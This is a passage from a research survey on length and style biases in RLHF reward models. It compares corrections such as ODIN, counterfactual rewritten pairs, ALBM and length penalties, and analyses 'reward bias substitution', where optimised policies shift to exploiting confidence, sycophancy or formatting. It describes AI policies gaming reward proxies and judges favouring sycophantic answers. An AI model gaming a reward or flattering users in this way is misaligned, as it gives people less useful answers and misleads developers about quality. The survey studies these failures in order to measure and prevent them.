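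But the loss depends only on the sum of the two scores. It would be just as low if the main expert learned the whole length bonus and the bias expert learned none. The difference in size, the learning rate and the noise make the intended split more likely, but the loss doesn't require it. The bias expert could also learn simple signs of real quality, which would then be missing from the reward.

The table shows average response lengths on Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, and the rank correlation between reward and length:

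| Starting model | Length before PPO | After PPO, plain reward model | After PPO, main expert | Correlation, plain | Correlation, main expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The method roughly halved the growth in length, though the correlations fell only modestly for LLaMA and Alpaca. The Alpaca policy's responses grew the most even though Alpaca had the lowest correlation, so the correlation on a fixed set of responses was a poor predictor of how much a policy would exploit length.

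Human raters gave the new Alpaca policy a win rate of 57% against the one trained with the plain reward model, counting ties as half. Shen and colleagues also trained a policy on the bias expert alone. Its responses had an average length of 684, almost as long as those of the policy trained with the plain reward model, but a separate reward model scored them below those of the starting policy. The bias expert had evidently learned to reward length, but Shen and colleagues say their method reduces the bias and may not remove it.

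### Two heads on one reward model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, put the length bias into a separate output, or head, of the same reward model. One head produces a quality reward $r^Q$ and the other a length reward $r^L$, each from the same internal representation of the response. Training uses three losses:

- **Ranking.** The usual preference loss, applied to the sum $r^Q+r^L$.
- **Length.** $|\mathrm{corr}(r^Q,L)|-\mathrm{corr}(r^L,L)$, computed within each batch. It is lowest, at −1, when the length head follows length perfectly and the quality head has no correlation with it.
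- **Orthogonality.** $|W_QW_L^\top|$, where $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the two heads' weights. It pushes the heads to use different directions in that representation.

Normalising the weights prevents the model from satisfying the last two losses by shrinking the weights to zero. Policy training discards the length head and uses only $r^Q$. Unlike the product of experts, this method explicitly trains one part of the model to learn length.

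Chen and colleagues trained the model from Vicuna-7B (2023) on 22,065 human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | Accuracy when the rejected response is longer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.8% | 39.3% |
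| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

Raters chose the longer response in 66% of test pairs. Given that rate and the models' accuracies, the plain model preferred the longer response in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN still chose the longer response more often than the raters did, although its rewards had almost no correlation with length.

A reward model can favor longer answers even when length and reward are uncorrelated, because the correlation pools responses to different prompts while preferences compare responses to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 50 and 100 words that score 0 and 1, and another has answers of 150 and 200 words that score −0.5 and 0.5. The correlation between length and reward is zero, yet the longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts. A reward model can reach zero correlation by lowering the scores of all responses to a prompt by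 the same amount on prompts that tend to have long answers, which leaves the preference loss unchanged.

Lamparth and colleagues observed a similar gap with a different length correction. The correction reduced the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, but for three of four recent reward models, the correlation within prompts was then negative and stronger than before.

ODIN's policies did improve. Chen and colleagues compared policies with similar average lengths, which limits the effect of a judge's own length bias. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, GPT-4 rated the best ODIN policies above the best ones trained with the plain reward model. This held for both PPO and a second reinforcement learning algorithm, even though the runs with the plain reward model included extra tuning and length penalties. Eight student raters also preferred the ODIN policies.

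### Pairs that change length or meaning

Another approach is to show the reward model the difference between length and content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variants:

- **Same meaning, different length.** The rewriter adds or removes filler, repetition and redundant sentences.
- **Different meaning, similar length.** It removes details or changes facts while keeping the response in the same of five length ranges.

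About 945,000 variants were created from 50,000 pairs in which the longer response had won. A small classifier checked whether each rewrite had preserved what it was supposed to, and rejected about 1% or less of each kind.

To find biased judgements, they scored each pair with a reference reward model, then replaced one response with versions that had the same meaning but different lengths. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of these replacements reversed the model's preference, which happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%). But rewording can change a score even when the length stays the same, so a control with rewordings of equal length would show how many reversals came from length.

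The training data use these reversals as labels. Suppose the reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A has been shortened to B's length. The new training pair then marks B as better than the shortened A, based on the reward model's own judgement. If shortening A removed useful detail, the pair teaches the model that the detail had no value. Other new pairs mark an original response as better than a version of the same length with worse content. The final set contained 412,286 pairs.

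Kim and colleagues used it to fine-tune reward models based on OpenLLaMA-3B (2023). One test used pairs from Chatbot Arena in which users had preferred a much shorter response. The researchers trained policies with PPO and compared them with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, adjusting the judge's results for length.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the shorter response won | Average on RewardBench | Policy's adjusted win rate | Policy's average length |
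|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 24.9% | 48.6% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| ODIN, rebuilt on OpenLLaMA-3B | 46.3% | 49.6% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| Plain, then fine-tuned on the new pairs | 49.3% | 50.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The first column shows that the corrected model lost most of its preference for long responses, but its score of 49.3% is about what random guessing would give. The RewardBench averages are also close to chance for all three models. No matching test covers pairs in which users preferred a much longer response, so these figures can't rule out overcorrection.

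The policy results are more convincing. The new pairs nearly doubled the policy's win rate and almost halved the length of its responses. Brevity alone doesn't explain the higher win rate, because the ODIN policy wrote equally short responses and did worse than the plain one. But as with Crome, some of the gain may come from the new information about quality in the rewritten pairs.

### When the extra detail is useful

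Consider three questions, each with a short correct answer and a longer correct one. The true gain is how much more the longer answer is worth:

| Question | What the longer answer adds | True gain | Gain after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I treat a burn? | Warnings that prevent further injury | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| How do I get wine out of wool? | A tip that stops the wool shrinking | 0.5 | −0.5 |
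| What is the capital of Australia? | Padding | 0 | −1 |

If all the short answers have one length and all the long ones another, reward is uncorrelated with length only when both groups have the same average reward. The long answers average 1 point more, so a correction that treats every question alike subtracts 1 point from each long answer. The reward model then gives a higher reward to the less useful answer about wool. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy divides the odds of the fuller answer by 2.7, when it should multiply them by 2.7.

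The original reward model in this example had no length bias, since it rewarded each answer for its true value, but the correction introduced one. The unconditional penalty of Wang and colleagues would do the same, because it also pushes the average rewards of different length bins together.

A more precise measurement of how reward varies with length still doesn't show how much of that variation is due to longer answers being better. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) describes how to estimate the bias from a batch of scored responses after training. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues fit a curve instead of assuming that reward rises with length in a straight line.

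### Tests on prompts that call for longer answers

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that the right reward for length depends on the prompt. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old may need a long answer, while a question about what makes garlic spicy may not. Their method, ALBM, keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt. The final reward is

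$$r(x,y)=r^Q(x,y)+g(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

where $g(x)$ sets how much length should count for that prompt. In the example, it could give credit for the longer answers about burns and wool and none for the one about Australia.

The reward models were trained from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to questions. In the table, "Balanced data" is a correction that changes the training data instead of the model.

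| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors on length-sensitive pairs | Errors on length-neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both older corrections reduced errors on length-neutral pairs but more than doubled them on length-sensitive ones, and overall accuracy fell. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection. But they divided the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, not by judging what each prompt needed. If length-sensitive pairs are those where the chosen answer was longer, any model that stops favoring long answers will make more errors on them, even if it now judges quality correctly.

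The direction of the errors is better evidence. ODIN and the balanced model made more errors on length-sensitive pairs than on length-neutral ones, and their rewards had a slight negative correlation with length (−0.07 and −0.11). Under the same reading of the two groups, this suggests that both models had begun to favor shorter answers.

Bu and colleagues also trained a policy with each reward model, and GPT-4o compared its responses with those of the policy trained on the plain one:

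| Reward model | Average length | Length-sensitive: wins, losses | Length-neutral: wins, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 125 | 20%, 56% | 30%, 34% |
| ODIN | 206 | 26%, 40% | 30%, 22% |
| ALBM | 228 | 40%, 30% | 34%, 26% |

The plain policy's responses had an average length of 261, compared with 198 for the starting model. Balancing the data made the policy's responses much shorter than the starting model's, and this policy lost most often on length-sensitive data. ODIN's policy did better than the plain one on length-neutral data but worse on length-sensitive data, as one would expect if it had lost credit for useful detail.

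The evidence is still limited. Every percentage in the comparison is an even number, which would fit a sample of only 50 prompts per group. With that sample size, ODIN's result on length-sensitive data would be 13 wins and 20 losses, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o's judgments may also be biased toward longer answers.

ALBM did better than both older corrections, but it learns the weight $g(x)$ from the same preference labels as the rest of the model. If raters overvalue padding on a certain kind of question, the third head can learn to reward padding on those questions.

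## What can a successful correction still miss?

A correction can eliminate a reward model's reliance on a feature on a fixed set of responses, while a policy trained with that model still exploits the feature or switches to a related one. Lamparth and colleagues call the switch reward bias substitution. It affects features that vary together in ordinary text, such as length and how confident a response sounds. A phrase that researchers insert at random doesn't vary with other features, so a test that uses one can easily miss the substitution.

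### Removing one feature from the reward

Let $\Phi$ be a list of a response's features, each measured from its average. The linear reliance of a reward $r$ on these features is the set of weights that fits the reward best on the audit distribution:

$$g=\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r]$$

These are ordinary regression weights. If confidence is on the list, the weight on length doesn't include the effect of confidence. The simplest correction subtracts the contribution of one feature $\phi_i$:

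$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-g_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

On the audit distribution, the new reward has zero weight on $\phi_i$ and unchanged weights on the other features. A test on those responses is bound to show success because the correction was derived from them. But the optimised policy writes different responses, and the reward's reliance on $\phi_i$ can be different on those.

Suppose a reward model adds $0.1L^2$ points for length, where $L$ is measured in standard deviations from the audit average. It rewards unusually long and unusually short responses equally, so if audit lengths follow a bell curve, the linear reliance on length is zero and the audit finds nothing to remove. Suppose the starting policy's responses have the same spread but are half a standard deviation longer on average. With $\beta=0.5$, optimisation still raises the average length, from 0.5 to 0.83 for the optimal policy.

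### An example with length and confidence

Correlated features cause trouble even when the reward is a simple weighted sum. Take a reward of $0.4L+0.2C$, where $C$ is confidence in standard deviations and neither feature improves the answer. In the starting policy's responses, both follow bell curves and have a correlation $\rho$ of −0.5, because longer responses tend to hedge more. The optimal policy's averages are

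$$\text{length: }\frac{0.4+0.2\rho}{\beta}\qquad\text{confidence: }\frac{0.2+0.4\rho}{\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.5$, this gives:

| Policy | Average length | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0 | 0 |
| Optimised on the original reward | +0.6 | 0 |
| Optimised after removing the length term | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The original reward favors both confident responses and longer ones. Longer responses hedge more, so the two effects cancel and confidence doesn't change. Removing the length term leaves only the reward for confidence, so confidence rises. Length falls below its starting value, even though the reward no longer depends on it, because confident responses tend to be shorter.

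In general, removing a weight $a$ from one feature changes the average of the other by $-\rho a/\beta$, so the other average rises only if the correlation is negative. With a correlation of +0.5, average confidence would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the correction would reduce both biases. Lamparth and colleagues' definition still counts this as redirection, because it includes any change in another spurious feature. The second feature also falls in the example they use to prove their main result, but the proof still holds if the sign of one correlation is reversed, which gives the harmful case where the second feature rises.

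Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A penalty on length could therefore favour responses that side with the user.

### Success, substitution, overcorrection and no effect

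Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy optimised on the original reward with the one optimised on the corrected reward. They check whether the true reward rose or fell, and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changed.

Adding quality to the example shows how each outcome arises. If the true reward is quality alone, and quality is uncorrelated with confidence, the correction changes average confidence and average quality each by −0.8 times that feature's correlation with length.

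| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.4 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.4 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Bias substitution also includes cases in which another spurious feature changes and quality stays the same.

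Overcorrection has two possible causes, and applying only part of the correction can help tell them apart. If subtracting half of the length term improves the true reward, the full correction was too large. If no fraction improves it, the feature carried real information about quality.

The last class, for corrections with no effect, fits planted phrases badly. If a correction stops a policy from using a meaningless phrase and changes nothing else, quality and the other features stay the same, so the correction is classed as having no effect even though it worked perfectly. Anyone applying the scheme to a planted feature also has to report how often the policy produces that feature.

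### Why fixed responses cannot settle the question

The first four rows of the table can all describe the same reward model and the same correction, used with four different starting policies. A benchmark that scores a fixed set of responses would give the same result in all four cases, even if it included the true quality of every response, because neither the responses nor their scores depend on the starting policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove their impossibility result with an example of this kind, using linear rewards and normally distributed features.

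The result assumes that the audit responses come from a source other than the starting policy, as they usually do in a public benchmark. If they come from the starting policy and $\beta$ is known, a researcher can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate what the optimised policy would do. This works poorly when the optimised policy often produces responses that are rare in the sample.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, not that benchmarks are useless. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

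Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the rewards. If length and confidence are independent in the two-feature example, removing the length term cuts the standard deviation of the reward from 0.45 to 0.20. Some training pipelines divide rewards by their standard deviation, so the correction would more than double the effective reward for confidence in those pipelines. Correcting one bias can therefore strengthen another even when the two features are uncorrelated.

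The choice of audit responses can change the correction. In a simulation with a curved reward, the estimated weight on the targeted feature was 1.0 on one audit set and −1.4 on another, where the feature's values were lower. Subtracting a negative weight makes the reward favour the feature more.

According to the matching sufficiency result, a researcher needs to know the average true reward and the average of each spurious feature for the policies optimised before and after the correction. The result follows almost directly from the definitions of the classes, but it assumes that the researcher can measure true reward and has a complete list of spurious features. It also assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay fixed, which is not true of the number of bullet points in a very short answer. If the list is incomplete, a test can show at most that none of the listed biases replaced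 the one removed. Averages can also hide changes, for example if a policy becomes more flattering on some prompts and less flattering on others.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

To look for substitution in a real training run, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, with GRPO. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a penalty of $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens. They ran four random seeds at each $\lambda$ of 0, 4 and 8, and trained every run for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts.

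They then tested the policies on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, where the model writes an answer and states how likely that answer is to be right, and on 1,000 multiple-choice MMLU questions. The brackets give 95% intervals.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 [194, 212] | 188 [181, 195] | 170 [161, 179] |
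| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% [78, 82] | 82% [80, 83] | 84% [82, 85] |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% [53, 58] | 52% [47, 57] | 41% [29, 52] |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% [59, 62] | 61% [59, 63] | 62% [60, 63] |

The larger penalty shortened the responses, but the policy also became much less accurate on TriviaQA. Its stated confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the chance that a correct answer got higher confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both problems. The policy's measured tendency to abandon correct answers under pushback did not change significantly.

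Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. But the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, and 15 of those came from lower accuracy, which suggests that the policy mostly became less accurate without becoming less sure.

It is also unclear how much length bias there was to redirect. Without a penalty, training lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, although the 256-token limit may have restricted the increase. With the larger penalty, responses became shorter than those of the untrained model, so the penalty created a reward for brevity rather than just cancelling a reward for length. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do damage that some benchmarks miss, but weaker evidence about what happens when a correction exactly removes an existing bias.

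The wide interval for TriviaQA at $\lambda=8$ also suggests that results differed a lot between seeds, so a single run could have shown a small loss or a very large one.

### Two published corrections and a survey of thirty works

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections on five reward models, using best-of-N sampling. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. *One Bias After Another* removes a direction in the reward model's internal representation that tracks length.

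The curve nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval, but not the correlation within prompts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five corrected models tended to give higher rewards to longer responses to the same prompt. For four of them, this within-prompt correlation was stronger than before the correction. It is the correlation that affects best-of-N, which chooses among responses to the same prompt.

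The effects on quality were mixed. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell below its original level in two cases and rose in two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points in one case. The second correction still improved the results for four of the five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues didn't track other spurious features in this test, so they can't tell whether the failures were substitution or overcorrection.

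They then surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning. They coded each one by its reported change in true reward and any reported changes in other spurious features. If a work gave uncertainties, they treated changes within the noise as zero. If it didn't, they used only the sign of the change. They counted evidence of success as sufficient only if it included a rise in true reward and measurements of the other features on a stated list, both taken from optimised policies.

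| What the evidence included | Works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose in the optimised policy, but changes in other spurious features were missing | 12 |
| No measurement of true reward in an optimised policy | 13 |

The five include the two corrections that Lamparth and colleagues themselves retested. None of the 30 works met the standard, but this doesn't mean all 30 corrections failed. Quality did improve for the 12 in the middle row, but it is unknown whether another bias grew at the same time.

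### Existing reward models have many biases at once

Researchers who plant a phrase usually know exactly which conspicuous feature they have to correct, but natural biases rarely occur alone. Zhang and colleagues used the twin comparisons described above to test seven preference models from 2024 or earlier for six formatting and style patterns. The table shows how often five of the models preferred the response with the pattern, counting ties as half.

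| Model | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 58.0% | 21.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
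| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |

The last two rows show a model before and after correction. Park and colleagues made OffsetBias by further training FsfairX on data meant to remove several biases, not including formatting. The preference for bold weakened but remained strong, while the preference for lists grew by 15.5 points, almost four standard errors with 200 pairs. The model also went from slightly favouring an affirmative tone to clearly penalising it.

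This could be substitution inside a reward model. But the new training data may have contained more lists in the preferred responses, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare policies trained on the two models. Either way, a model that its developers call debiased can have a stronger bias than before on a feature they didn't check.

### How closely natural biases follow the training data

With natural features, researchers have to work backwards from a finished model. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) did this for length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They studied four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public Skywork preference dataset.

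For each feature, the study used the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues to make 100 pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which response was better. The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness.

The training data explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, people chose the structured response 65.5% of the time when only one response was structured, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. If each feature were the only one, these rates would give best weights of 0.64 for structure and 0.18 for jargon.

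Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models exaggerate such patterns. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. But even a bonus of 0.18 would decide every comparison between two otherwise equal responses. A consistent preference for jargon therefore doesn't prove that the model learned a larger bonus than its data supported.

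The labels also don't fully explain the models' preferences. Vagueness correlated with people's choices about as much in the training data as in the rewritten pairs, yet the models favoured vague responses far more often than people did. This preference may have come from other features that accompany vagueness, or from the underlying language model.

The models strongly preferred structured responses, and people preferred them at about the same rate. A researcher who assumed that the right rate was 50% would have removed a preference that people share.

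The correction in this study had that problem. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and trained the reward models on the new pairs. In effect, they planted the feature with a reliability of zero, which teaches a reward model to penalise it rather than ignore it. If structured responses are preferred in 65.5 of 100 discordant pairs, adding 31 such pairs balances the data, and adding more reverses the bias.

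After the correction, the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, with almost no change in average RewardBench accuracy. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the original models favoured structure no more than people did and favoured sycophancy less. With only 100 pairs per feature, increases this small could also be due to chance.

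### What only a planted feature can show

Despite these differences, planted features still have the advantage that the researcher knows the correct reward, whereas even human judgements of lists may be biased. The researcher can also train a reward model on the original data, without the planted feature, and optimise a policy against it. These two models show what a perfect correction would produce. The corrected policy should match the policy from the original data in every respect, including length, confidence, accuracy and use of the phrase. The original data have their own biases, but these are the same on both sides of the comparison.

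Researchers can test for substitution by planting two features that depend on each other. Suppose a starting policy opens every response with either phrase A or phrase B, each half of the time, and the reward model adds $\ln 4$ points for either one. Optimisation then leaves the rates unchanged. If a correction removes only the bonus for A, the optimal policy with $\beta=1$ uses B in 80% of responses. The correct rate is still 50%, so the extra 30 percentage points measure the substitution.

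Neither of the earlier experiments with two planted features tested this. Liu and colleagues measured only one of the two features, and Zhang and colleagues applied no correction.

### Measurements for a convincing test

The first test should use pairs that reverse the planted correlation, because this test requires few resources. A second test, in which the feature is random, is necessary to catch overcorrection. Ng and colleagues reversed the correlation when they tested CARD, but they did not train a policy.

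The second measurement is how often the feature appears in an optimised policy's output, counted per response. Wang and colleagues trained policies to test CRM, but reported only the share of prompts on which all 50 samples contained the phrase. A good design compares policies trained on the original, planted and corrected reward models, with several seeds for each. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend repeating the comparison with a starting model from a different family, because the same correction can work with one starting model and fail with another.

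Researchers can use the same outputs to track features they didn't plant. Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction. With 500 responses per policy, the frequency of a feature that appears in about half of them has to change by roughly 6 percentage points to stand out from sampling noise, and differences between seeds raise that threshold.

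Measuring quality requires a judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases, and language models are risky judges for some features. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the more sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Questions with known answers avoid this problem, but the length-penalty experiment shows why one such benchmark isn't enough.

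Finally, the reward model has to remain accurate. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove a natural preference for bold with a two-headed reward model like ODIN's, but used the number of bold words where ODIN uses length. Bold appears in fewer than 2% of responses, so many training batches contained none and the penalty became unstable. They then grouped the pairs containing bold and skipped the penalty in batches without any. For comparison, they deleted every pair in which either response had bold or a list, which removed 57% of the data. The last four columns show accuracy on RewardBench, excluding pairs in which only one response had the format.

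| Correction | Bold version wins | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Two heads | 56.0% | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two heads, grouped batches | 54.5% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Deleting the pairs | 49.0% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

All three corrections removed most of the preference for bold, but only the version with grouped batches avoided a substantial loss of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether correcting for bold alone changed the model's preference for lists.
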